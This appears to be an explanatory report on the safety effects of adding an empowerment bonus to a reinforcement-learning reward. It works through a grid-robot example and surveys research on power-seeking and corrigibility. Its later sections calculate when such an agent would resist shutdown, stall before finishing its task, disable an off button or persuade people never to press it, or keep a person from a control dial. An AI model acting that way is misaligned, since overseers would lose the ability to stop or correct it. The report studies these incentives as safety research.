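# Safety effects of adding an empowerment bonus to a task reward

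## What an empowerment bonus is and how it is mixed with a task reward

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a measure that would apply to any creature or machine that can sense and act. It grows roughly with the number of different outcomes the agent could bring about from its current state, whether or not it ever does.

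In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error to collect reward. Some designers add a term for empowerment, called an empowerment bonus, to the reward for the task they want done.

An empowerment bonus rewards an agent for having control, which could change how it responds to shutdown, resources and irreversible actions. A robot that is switched off controls nothing, a robot with more tools usually controls more, and an irreversible action may permanently remove options. Whether the bonus changes the agent's behavior, and how strongly, depends on how the designers compute it and how much weight they give it.

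### States, actions and reward on a small grid

A robot moves around a five-by-five grid of cells enclosed by a wall. The grid and the numbers computed on it below are an original illustration, not published results. At each step the robot moves up, down, left or right, but if it drives into the wall it stays where it is. Its designers want it to keep watch at a door in one corner.

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) lays out the standard vocabulary in full. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which here means the cell the robot occupies and whether it is switched on. An action is one of the four moves. The task reward, R, is a number the designers assign to each step, say 1 if the robot is at the door and 0 if it is elsewhere. A policy is the rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over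 actions, for each state.

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the door. With γ = 0.9, it collects a discounted total of 10 if it starts at the door and stays there forever, and 7.29 if it starts three moves away. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 2 and 0.25, so having to walk to the door first reduces the total by a much larger proportion. The optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted total, but a trained agent may fall short of it.

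Researchers call a set-up like this a Markov decision process. The next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there, and the rules for both are fixed before anyone picks a policy.

### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin and colleagues borrowed their definition from the theory of communication. Treat the agent's next actions as a message and the state that follows as what arrives at the other end of the line. Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits that the arriving state carries, on average, about the actions. It depends on how often the sender uses each action. The capacity of the channel is the largest value that I can take over all such choices, and that capacity is the empowerment of the starting state s:

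E(s) = max I(next k actions; state after k steps), given the start s

The number k is the lookahead. It is separate from the discount factor, which weighs rewards and plays no part in this formula.

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani show in their introductory chapter *Empowerment* (2013). From the centre of the floor, the robot can reach four different cells in one action, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the robot where it is, so there are three distinct results and empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. These figures depend slightly on which actions are allowed. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), also by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, the agent may also do nothing, so an open cell gives log₂ 5, or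 2.32 bits.

Empowerment here depends on how many different cells the robot can end up in. With a lookahead of two, the robot has sixteen possible sequences of moves from the centre but can reach only nine cells, because some sequences, such as up-then-left and left-then-up, finish in the same cell. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, rather than the 4 bits it would have if all sixteen sequences finished in different cells.

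Suppose a cell halfway along one wall now contains a control panel with a four-setting dial, and every action consists of a move and a choice of setting. The choice of setting has no effect away from the panel, so the centre still scores 2 bits with a one-step lookahead. At the panel, the robot can reach four positions (three neighbouring cells, or its current cell if it pushes against the wall) with the dial at any of its four settings, which gives 16 distinct states, or 4 bits.

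At the other extreme, a switched-off robot has zero empowerment, because only one outcome is possible whatever it "chooses", and log₂ 1 = 0. Klyubin and colleagues treated a dead agent the same way, suggesting that empowerment falls to zero once a predator has eaten the agent. Salge and colleagues call vanishing empowerment equivalent to death. The shutdown calculation starts from zero empowerment in the off state.

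Noise lowers empowerment even when the number of reachable states stays the same. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes mutual information as the uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose the open floor is slippery, so that each move goes the intended way with probability 0.7 and each of the three other ways with probability 0.1. The first term is still at most 2 bits, but the second is 1.36 bits, so empowerment at the centre falls to 0.64 bits, less than a reliable choice between two cells would give. If every direction had probability 0.25, empowerment would be zero, even if the robot moved a lot. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, found the same pattern in a simulated maze with random teleporters. Their empowerment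 estimate collapsed at each teleporter entrance, where the agent cannot control where it lands.

The "max" in the formula means that empowerment is calculated for the mixture of actions that carries the most information about the outcome. Suppose a machine has three actions, one that always sends it left, one that always sends it right, and a spin that sends it either way at random. If it uses all three equally often, its actions carry 0.67 bits, but if it drops the spin and uses the other two equally often, they carry 1 bit, which is its empowerment. For larger noisy problems, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best mixture by repeated adjustment.

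That best mixture is used only to score the state. Salge and colleagues stress that an agent seeking empowerment need not follow it when acting. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures the empowerment of a human who shares a world with a robot, makes the same point about the human. The robot at the panel scores 4 bits even if it never changes the dial.

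The designer partly decides what counts as a different outcome. The 2005 definition uses the agent's sensor reading, so control that the agent cannot perceive adds nothing. Klyubin and colleagues showed this with a box that an agent could push around a grid. With a lookahead of five, empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 near it when the agent's sensor registered the box, but the box made no difference when the sensor did not. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, found that this choice changed behaviour in a simulated arena containing a four-legged robot and a ball. The robot learned to walk to the middle of the arena when they defined empowerment over everything, and to the ball when they defined it over the ball's position alone.

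Recent work also changes the original definition in more technical ways. Klyubin and colleagues fixed the whole action sequence in advance, whereas Ji and colleagues and Garg and colleagues count "skills", which are policies that can react along the way, and use a discounted distribution of future states instead of the state after exactly k steps. Continuous worlds require another change, because an agent there could in principle distinguish infinitely many outcomes. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning for mobile agents, adds a little artificial noise to the outcome and shows that the amount of noise does not affect which states score highest. The basic idea is the same in all these versions, but values in bits are not always comparable between papers.

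### The mixed reward

The simplest way to combine the two is to pay the agent, at each step,

R + βE

where R is the task reward, E is the empowerment of the agent's current state and β is a weight that the designer chooses. The weight works as an exchange rate: it says how many units of task reward one bit of control is worth. Doubling every task reward while leaving β alone therefore halves the bonus in relative terms.

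With β = 0.5, no slipping and a lookahead of one, standing at the door on the robot's floor earns 1 for the task plus 0.5 × 1.58 for control, or about 1.79 a step. Standing at the panel earns nothing for the task but 0.5 × 4 = 2 for control, so over a long run the optimal policy abandons the door. At β = 0.1 the totals are 1.16 and 0.4, and the robot does its task. Salge and colleagues had warned that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state its designers want if that state is not a highly empowered one. Adding a task reward can correct this, but only if it has enough weight relative to empowerment.

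### Two versions that behave differently

"Adding empowerment to the reward" can mean two things, and Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, worked out both. Both use a lookahead of one. (They put a scaling factor on the task reward as well, taken as 1 here.)

One version rewards the information in the policy's own actions. At each step the agent receives

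R + β log [ p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(a | s′, s) is the probability an observer would assign to that action after seeing only s and the next state s′. The ratio is large when the next state reveals which action the agent took and that action was hard to predict beforehand. The logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the policy's choices, is the mutual information between the action and the next state.

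If a robot at the centre of the dry floor, with no panel installed, always moves up, its next position identifies its action with certainty. But the action was already certain from its policy, so the ratio is 1 and the bonus is log 1 = 0. A robot that chooses among the four moves with equal probability gets log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In this version, an agent gets no bonus for having options unless it varies its actions. When each action leads with certainty to a different result, the bonus simply rewards randomness, much like the entropy bonus that many reinforcement-learning algorithms already use for other reasons.

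The reward for moving up depends on how often the policy moves up, so changing the policy also changes the reward used to judge it, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process. The observer's guess p changes with the policy too. Leibfried and colleagues therefore needed a new proof that the problem has a single set of optimal values. They also proved that these values can be found by running a Blahut–Arimoto-style loop inside the usual iterative calculation of values.

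In their other version, the designers first train a policy for empowerment alone. They then freeze it, calculate how many bits its actions carry in each state, and add β times that number to the task reward whenever the agent is in that state. Each state's bonus is fixed before the agent starts on the task, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process. The standard theory applies, including the result that some optimal policy is deterministic. Because the bonus depends only on the state, a robot can stand at the panel, push against the wall forever and still collect the full bonus.

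The reward R + βE is of this fixed kind, except that Leibfried and colleagues train their frozen policy to gather information over the whole future, so it may give up some information now to reach a better position later. The bonus they assign to a state can therefore be lower than E(s), but never higher. In their practical algorithm, the empowerment policy is still learning while the agent trains on the task, so the bonuses keep changing until that learning settles.

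### Why designers add one, and where

Designers usually add an empowerment bonus because task rewards are often sparse. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an example from Aubret and colleagues, the player scores only by finding an object or reaching the exit of a room. An agent that acts at random almost never completes the long sequence of moves this takes, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Designers can write extra rewards for intermediate steps by hand, but that takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong in unexpected ways. Empowerment gives the agent some signal everywhere without anyone describing the task. Leibfried and colleagues used the bonus partly because they expected it to help most at the start of training, when the policy is still poor, and in simulated robots it often did.

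Sources disagree about whether empowerment is suited to exploration. Salge and colleagues say it is not designed for that, because an agent that already has plenty of control has no reason to seek out anything new. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents it as a guide to exploration. Garg and colleagues argue for that use on the grounds that a state with many possible futures is a good place to search from.

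They also warn that simply adding empowerment to the reward can keep the agent from leaving high-empowerment states, which is the problem with the robot at the panel. They instead train a network to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere along a trajectory, and add β times that prediction to the objective the policy maximises, so the agent isn't penalised for leaving a high-empowerment state. They also reduce β steadily to zero by halfway through training. On simulated tasks with sparse rewards, such as steering a four-legged robot through a maze or moving a cube with a robot arm, the bonus improved on their basic learning method in five combinations of task and dataset and roughly matched it in the rest.

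Other recent work uses empowerment without mixing it with a task reward. Ji and colleagues make it the only reward in simulated robotics and in the survival game Crafter. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses it to train an agent before the agent is given a task. Both kinds of study provide evidence about the effects of a drive for control, but less evidence about what happens when that drive competes with a task reward.

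The closest work on language models measures empowerment but does not train on it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner's *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses records of what an agent did to estimate how much control it has. Garg and colleagues adapt this method for one of their comparisons. Nothing in this research shows that a developer trains a frontier language model with an empowerment bonus, but experiments on mazes and simulated robots cannot rule it out.

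## Seeking control for its own sake and seeking it for the task

An agent can have reasons to seek control without an empowerment bonus. Suppose the designers reward the robot on the five-by-five floor only for watching the door. The robot still has reason to keep its battery charged and stay switched on, because otherwise it can't watch the door and earns no reward. This is an instrumental incentive, a reason to want something because it helps to obtain something else that earns reward. An empowerment bonus adds an intrinsic reason by rewarding control whether or not it helps the robot watch the door.

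The bonus gives the robot a reason to go to the control panel, but the task does not, because the panel's dial has no effect on the door. The bonus also keeps rewarding control at every step, whereas an instrumental incentive ends once more control would no longer help with the task.

Most of the theory about power-seeking AI concerns instrumental incentives, and only part of it carries over to an agent with a bonus.

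### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to test the claim that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power. They needed a measure of control that did not depend on any one goal, so they averaged over many. POWER is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, if someone handed it a reward function at random:

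POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted total reward that any policy can get from state s under the reward function R, and the average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front converts the total to a per-step value, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

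An example constructed for the report shows how this differs from empowerment. In both state A and state B, the agent has four actions that lead to four different states, so one-step empowerment is 2 bits at each. After A, all four states lead to the same dead end, while after B the agent stays in whichever state it picked.

Now the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With γ near 1, almost everything the agent earns from A comes from the dead end, whose reward averages 0.5, so POWER at A is about 0.5. From B the agent can settle in the best of four states, and the highest of four such draws averages 0.8, so POWER at B is 0.8 whatever the discount factor. The gap shrinks as the future counts for less, because POWER at A is 0.8(1 − γ) + 0.5γ, which is 0.65 at γ = 0.5 and approaches 0.8 as γ falls to zero.

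A longer lookahead would fix this case, since two-step empowerment is 0 bits at A and still 2 bits at B. But Turner and colleagues built two environments that empowerment can't distinguish at any lookahead. In both, the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one. In one environment, choosing the intermediate state also determines the final state, while in the other the agent can choose the two independently. Empowerment is the same in both because it depends only on where the agent can be after k steps, not on its route. POWER is higher where the agent can choose independently, because some reward functions reward both the intermediate and the final state. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring control over whole paths could repair empowerment.

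Empowerment can also rise sharply where POWER barely changes. Turner and colleagues proved that if two states can each reach the other in one certain step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. On the robot's floor (again an original calculation), with γ = 0.99, stepping from the neighbouring open cell to the control panel therefore changes POWER by at most 0.01, because the robot can always walk over to the panel if it needs the dial. But the same step doubles one-step empowerment, from 2 bits to 4. An empowerment bonus can thus pull an agent strongly towards a state that is barely more useful in general than the one next to it, so theorems about POWER don't transfer directly to agents with such a bonus.

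### What Turner and colleagues proved

The theorems concern finite Markov decision processes in which the reward depends on the state and the agent follows an optimal policy. They are claims about "most" reward functions. Shuffling which state gets which reward, in every possible way, turns any reward function into a family of reward functions. A tendency holds for most reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many members favour it as oppose it.

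Suppose the agent must choose once between states A and B, with γ very close to 1, and that the dead end and B's four states each have a different reward. The agent should choose A only if the dead end has the highest of the five rewards, which is true in a fifth of the ways to assign them. It should choose B in the other four-fifths, because B offers more places to settle.

Turner and colleagues proved that, for any discount factor, one action tends to be optimal over another if the futures it opens contain a copy of the futures the other opens, and the agent has no other route to either. The copy is valid only if swapping states in pairs makes the futures match exactly. The choice between A and B fails this test because every path through A visits one state and then drops into another, and no path through B does that. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetries are hard to find.

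Their more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case of γ = 1. This average depends only on the long-run pattern the agent settles into, not on rewards along the way. If one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining patterns, optimal policies for most reward functions end up in the larger set. These policies therefore tend not to settle in any particular state when they could settle elsewhere. Designers often model shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so for most reward functions such an agent avoids shutdown. Similarly, in Pac-Man with its usual score removed, most reward functions make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, because the game-over screen is only one of thousands of places to end up.

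This result covers only where an optimal agent ends up, not how it gets there. Optimal agents also don't always tend to favor the state with more POWER. Turner and colleagues constructed a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions when rewards are drawn uniformly. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real agents often see only part of their situation. They suggest that agents with γ near 1 will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they label this a conjecture.

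### From the theorem to dangerous behaviour

A good deal has to be true before the theorem yields a dangerous agent:

- For most reward functions, optimal policies keep options open and avoid shutdown.
- The reward that designers actually choose is like most reward functions in this respect.
- The trained agent pursues its reward.
- It wants control enough to override whatever else it values.
- More control for the agent means less for people.

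Only the claim about most reward functions is a theorem, and it holds under the conditions above. Two papers by the philosopher David Thorstad criticize the remaining steps: *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The later paper reuses much of the earlier one, so they amount to a single critique.

Thorstad objects most directly to treating the designers' reward as a typical shuffle. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one. Likewise, we learn little about an agent from the fact that most shuffles of its values would make it avoid shutdown, unless its training could easily have produced those shuffles. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that designers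 try to specify good rewards, and say only that it may be hard to find ones without bad incentives.

The objection rules out any quick inference from "most reward functions" to "probably this agent", but it is less reassuring about shutdown. The door robot earns more switched on than off, even though its reward is entirely ordinary and not the result of an unlucky shuffle.

Thorstad also asks what happens if designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting one sheep or counting two, that the agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give designers an easy way to retire unwanted agents. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally and see Dreamland as no better than shutdown.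 But then the number of states an agent can reach doesn't reliably indicate which states it will prefer, which undermines the original argument about shutdown as well.

An agent can also want some control without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad points out that money helps with most people's goals, yet most people don't rob banks. He separates the claim that power would be useful from the claim that agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Avoiding shutdown supports the strongest claim only indirectly, because it would make a dangerous agent harder to stop but doesn't explain why the agent was dangerous.

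Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He considers agents that maximise expected utility in a finite tree of choices, without discounted rewards. Their utilities are drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. Such an agent is strictly more likely to choose one option over another if the first gives it every prospect the second does and some further ones. Survival usually meets this condition because, with a little idealisation, an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get whatever would have followed from its destruction.

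Most real choices trade some options for others, though, and the prediction often fails for those choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. "Ruling out" lets the agent eliminate one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. "Boosting" lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. Which one the agent prefers depends on its goals. If it likes every outcome but one, it prefers ruling out, which raises its chance of a good outcome from 5/6 to certainty. If it likes only one outcome, it prefers boosting, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. He thinks instrumental arguments predict more when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about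 almost anything is useful for almost any goal.

### What an empowerment bonus changes

When the reward includes an empowerment bonus, we don't need the claim about most reward functions, because the designers have written down R + βE and we can calculate what it favours. The objection about shuffles doesn't apply either, because the designers deliberately rewarded control. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should think it no more likely to be attracted to power for its own sake than averse to it, but an empowerment bonus is meant to create that attraction.

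The bonus can also make behaviour predictable where instrumental reasoning does not determine it. One-step empowerment is 0.42 bits for ruling out and 0.21 bits for boosting (an original calculation), so an agent that maximised the bonus alone would choose ruling out, whichever outcomes it would otherwise prefer.

Dreamland also looks different to an agent with an empowerment bonus. Suppose it has 1,024 states and the agent can move from any of them to any other in one step. The agent's empowerment is then log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, at every step. This is true whether or not the agent cares how many sheep it counts, as long as the designers' definition of an outcome treats the counts as different. So a harmless decoy might work rather well on an agent with a large bonus, although an agent in Dreamland isn't doing its job.

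The other premises remain. Someone still has to show that the trained agent pursues its reward. Thorstad distinguishes the function that training rewards from whatever the agent learns to pursue internally, and a bonus directly changes only the training reward. (Krakovna and Kramár's 2023 theorem, which extends this line of work to trained agents, bears on the same gap.)

The bonus also has to be large enough to draw the robot away from its task. At β = 0.1, the robot stays at the door even though the panel offers 4 bits. Thorstad worries about the step from some interest in power to an overriding interest. For a given β, whether the interest is overriding depends on how many bits the agent can gain and how much task reward it must give up for them.

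Whether more control for the agent means less for people depends on the situation. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so they all have complete power over the pizza at once. He expects that when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power will come at least partly at the expense of others'. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

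As an original example of a rivalrous case, suppose a person resets the control panel's dial after each of the robot's moves, regardless of the setting the robot chose. The robot's choice of setting then has no lasting effect, so its empowerment at the panel drops from 4 bits to 2. Keeping the person away from the dial would add 2β per step to the robot's reward. If the person had a separate dial that didn't interfere with the robot's, the bonus would give the robot no reason to keep them away.

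### Do universal agents seek control for its own sake?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues much more broadly that even a universal agent, one that does as well as possible across all computable environments, seeks power intrinsically as well as instrumentally. If that were right, an explicit bonus would only add to a drive that very capable agents already have.

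Their starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Self-AIXI is a learning version that predicts its own future actions with a weighted mixture of policies, instead of searching through every plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add to it a penalty for the divergence between this mixture and the optimal policy, and connect the penalty to empowerment through an equation that amounts to:

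variational empowerment = mutual information − policy divergence

"Variational" means that an approximation stands in for a quantity that is hard to compute. As the agent learns, its mixture approaches the optimal policy and the divergence goes to zero. The paper takes this to mean that the agent maximises its empowerment, and concludes that the agent seeks out states with many options.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the divergence can vanish while the mutual information stays at zero. As an original example, suppose an agent in the off state has two actions, neither of which does anything, and the optimal policy picks each half the time. If the agent's mixture starts by giving one action a probability of 90%, the divergence is 0.74 bits and variational empowerment is −0.74 bits. As the mixture improves to 50–50, variational empowerment rises to zero, the highest value it can have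 in the off state, but the agent is still switched off. Only the approximation has improved, from a lower bound on the mutual information to its exact value.

A shrinking divergence means the agent is getting closer to the optimal policy, but where that policy leads depends on the reward. If the only reward lies in A's dead end, an agent that has learned the optimal policy will go there, where its empowerment is zero.

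The derivation has another problem. Mutual information depends on how much seeing the outcome changes the probability of an action. Hayashi and Takahashi set the probability after the outcome equal to the optimal policy's own probability for the action, which depends only on what came before the action. Taken literally, this means that with a lookahead of one, seeing the outcome never changes the action's probability, so the mutual information is zero in every state.

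Their appendix also argues that the added penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged and that the agent still converges on AIXI's behaviour, which counts against the intrinsic reading. If so, reward maximisation would have produced any power-seeking in the fully trained agent even without the penalty, so that power-seeking is instrumental. An intrinsic drive for power could affect behaviour only during learning.

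The paper also describes an agent choosing between a region with many possible actions and a region with few, when both offer the same short-term reward. It argues that an agent that looks only at reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more control. That is true of an agent with an empowerment bonus. But AIXI plans far beyond the short term, and it would prefer that region for instrumental reasons if the extra actions could earn it more reward later. The paper has no experiments, so it offers no evidence on whether a learning agent drifts towards high-empowerment states before it converges.

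## Why the bonus gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown

An agent that has finished its task has no more task reward to earn, so it loses nothing when a person switches it off. An empowerment bonus changes that, because the agent can keep earning the bonus as long as it stays on.

Suppose the robot on the five-by-five floor has finished its watch at the door, and a person orders it to stop. If it complies, it enters the off state, where its task reward and its empowerment are both zero, so complying is worth 0. If it resists, it pays a cost c once, perhaps the effort of driving out of the person's reach, and then earns βE per step forever. Discounted, those bonuses add up to βE/(1 − γ), so resisting is worth

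βE/(1 − γ) − c

The optimal policy resists if this is greater than zero, which happens when β is above the threshold

β* = c(1 − γ)/E

Take c = 1, γ = 0.99 and E = 2 bits, which is the robot's one-step empowerment everywhere on the plain floor except in the corners. Then β* = 0.005. (This calculation and the robot calculations below are original, not published results.)

Without the bonus, resisting shutdown is worth −1, so the robot complies. At β = 0.1, resisting is worth 19. At that same weight, the robot stayed at the door and ignored the control panel, so the bonus looks harmless while the robot is working. But 0.1 is twenty times the weight at which the robot starts to resist shutdown afterwards, because during the job it weighs the bonus against a task reward at every step, and once the job is over it weighs the bonus only against a single penalty for resisting.

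The threshold β* falls as γ approaches 1, and the lookahead affects it by changing E. If resisting succeeds only half the time, β* doubles to 0.01. If the person repeats the order at every step and each refusal incurs another penalty of 1, the robot resists only when βE is greater than c. This requires a β above 0.5, which is much higher than in the basic example. The example assumes that the robot follows the optimal policy.

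### Why the off state is worth zero

Whether an agent avoids shutdown depends on the reward assigned to shutdown as well as on the bonus. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies a version of AIXI that already knows its environment, and models death as an inescapable state with a reward of zero. It proves that the agent avoids actions certain to kill it immediately if all rewards are non-negative and some action is worth more than zero, but seeks death if all rewards outside the death state are negative. Empowerment is never negative, so if shutdown is also worth zero, an empowerment bonus can only raise the value of staying on relative to shutdown.

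Designers could offset this by penalizing the robot for every step it stays on. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.2 cancels the bonus from 2 bits. But at the control panel the robot has 4 bits and still gains 0.2 per step, so the penalty has to match the bonus for the most control the robot could reach.

Zero is the right value for a dead machine's empowerment. A rusting robot may pass through many states, but its actions don't select among them, so they carry no information about what follows. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) relies on the same fact when it links greater empowerment to a greater capacity to avoid death. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) argues that real death is a high-entropy state, because the body breaks down, and so ought to attract agents that seek entropy, or varied futures, rather than empowerment,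 unless they distinguish themselves from their surroundings.

### Stalling before the task is finished

Nobody has to give an order for this problem to arise. Suppose the robot's last job is to lock the door, which earns a reward of F and ends the episode. If it never locks the door, it collects bonuses worth βE/(1 − γ), so the optimal policy stalls when

βE/(1 − γ) > F

This is the shutdown calculation with the finishing reward F in place of c, since the robot now gives up a reward to stay on instead of taking a penalty. At β = 0.1 and 2 bits, stalling is worth 20, so the robot won't lock the door even for a finishing reward of 10. With F = 1, stalling begins at β = 0.005, the same weight at which resistance began.

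A time limit doesn't change this threshold. If the robot can be sure of locking the door whenever it tries, and stalling forever would beat locking it now, then waiting until the last permitted step would too, so the robot locks the door as late as possible.

An agent can also neglect its task when there is no episode to prolong, as the robot does at the panel when β = 0.5. Belikov compares an agent stuck in this way to a person hooked on a computer game. He doubts that changing the agent can solve this and suggests relying on other agents instead. Unpredictable neighbours lower the agent's empowerment, and rivals may force it to move on. He adds that this might fail if the other agents behave too predictably or give way too easily.

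### The chance of interruption

Unpredictable people create a further incentive if they hold the off switch. Put the robot at the control panel, where its next action selects one of sixteen outcomes and its empowerment is 4 bits. Now suppose that at each step a person switches it off with probability p, whatever it does. The robot's action determines the outcome only when the person doesn't press, so its empowerment is

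E = (1 − p) × 4 bits

With p = 0.25, that leaves 3 bits. Disabling the button restores the fourth bit, which is worth β per step.

The robot loses this bit even on steps when nobody presses the button, because empowerment depends on what might happen. If the off state is permanent, a press also takes away all the robot's later bonuses, which is a far larger loss. Staying at the panel with the button working is worth about 11.7β in total, compared with 400β once the button is disabled. Any agent with a steady source of reward has a reason to avoid this larger loss. The lost bit is specific to empowerment, and it remains even if a press doesn't reduce the robot's later rewards.

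The calculation assumes that the person's decision is independent of the robot's action. Suppose instead that the person switches the robot off only when it chooses one of four forbidden outcomes among the sixteen. A quarter of its possible choices still lead to shutdown, but the robot now knows which ones. It can reach twelve ordinary outcomes plus the off state, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, instead of 3. If only the robot could press the off switch, the switch would add a seventeenth outcome and raise its empowerment from 4 bits to 4.09. With a one-step lookahead, the bonus therefore gives the robot a reason to prefer predictable oversight, but no reason to remove a switch that nobody else uses.

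In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues more broadly about capable agents that treat their goal as settled and see no corrective value in being overruled. For almost any such goal, the standing chance that people will step in lowers how much of it the agent can expect to achieve. Clark adds that this gives the agent an incentive to act only if it has some way of reducing that chance that gains it more than it loses. In his argument the loss comes from work the agent would leave undone, so an agent that has finished its task has nothing to protect, whereas the robot at the panel still has a bit of empowerment to recover.

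Clark also points out that an agent can weaken human control without harming anyone, for instance through influence or by making itself indispensable. The robot could do this by persuading the person never to press the button, which reduces p to zero and earns the same extra β per step as cutting the wire.

Making the agent unsure about its task does not remove this incentive. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, accepts that an agent still learning what people value has a reason to follow a shutdown instruction, as long as the instruction gives it information about which actions are valuable. An order to stop may be evidence that the agent has misunderstood its task. But if the designers have fixed the bonus in its reward, the order gives it no evidence about whether control is worth having.

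A learning agent may also misjudge p. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the course it actually follows, tends to zero even when the real chance doesn't, because it only observes histories in which it survived. Such an agent would expect to gain little from disabling the button. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, designers usually train an agent over many episodes, and it can experience the consequences of shutdown in some of them.

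### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent with an empowerment bonus accepts or resists being switched off. The closest evidence comes from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), which placed simulated agents in a small world of blocks they could dig up and stack. The agents had no task. At each turn, they chose the action that led to the situation with the highest estimated empowerment over the next fifteen actions.

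In one version, lava spread across the world and killed any agent next to it. A dead agent's move commands did nothing. The agents received no penalty for dying, but none died in about 50 trials. They ignored the lava at first, while it cut off only a few of their options. As it closed in, most built a small island, some dug sealed tunnels, and others stopped the flow with dams and trenches.

This is good evidence that vanishing empowerment can be enough to make an agent preserve itself, sometimes by inventive means. It is weaker evidence about the threshold β*, because no task reward competed with empowerment. The agents also had an exact model of their world, so they could plan without learning, and the danger they faced was lava rather than a person telling them to stop. A direct test would train agents at several values of β, tell them to stop after the task, and record how much reward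 they gave up to keep running.

### Penalties for resisting

Designers could penalize resistance more heavily. At β = 0.1, the robot gains 19 by resisting, so any extra penalty above 19 makes compliance optimal. If the designers catch the robot resisting only half the time, the extra penalty has to exceed 38.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call penalizing resistance to shutdown "generally unsatisfactory". An agent that still gains from staying on has a reason to search for ways to stay on that the designers' definition of resistance doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues consider it dangerous to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare the penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

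This objection is weak for a robot with four moves, because its designers can list every way it might resist. Soares and colleagues themselves say that simple agents are easy to make obedient, and that the difficulty begins when an agent can consider disabling its shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. The toaster comparison fits an empowerment bonus unusually well, though, because the designers added the bonus themselves and could reduce it, just as they could turn down a heating element they had installed.

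The designers might, for instance, stop paying the bonus as soon as someone orders a shutdown. Resisting after the order is then worth −c. But the robot now loses its bonus when the order is given, so it has a reason to prevent the order instead.

### Paying the agent to shut down

Designers could instead compensate the robot for the bonuses it loses by shutting down. At β = 0.1, the idle robot loses bonuses worth 20. If it receives 20 for shutting down when ordered, complying is worth 20 and resisting is worth 19, so it complies.

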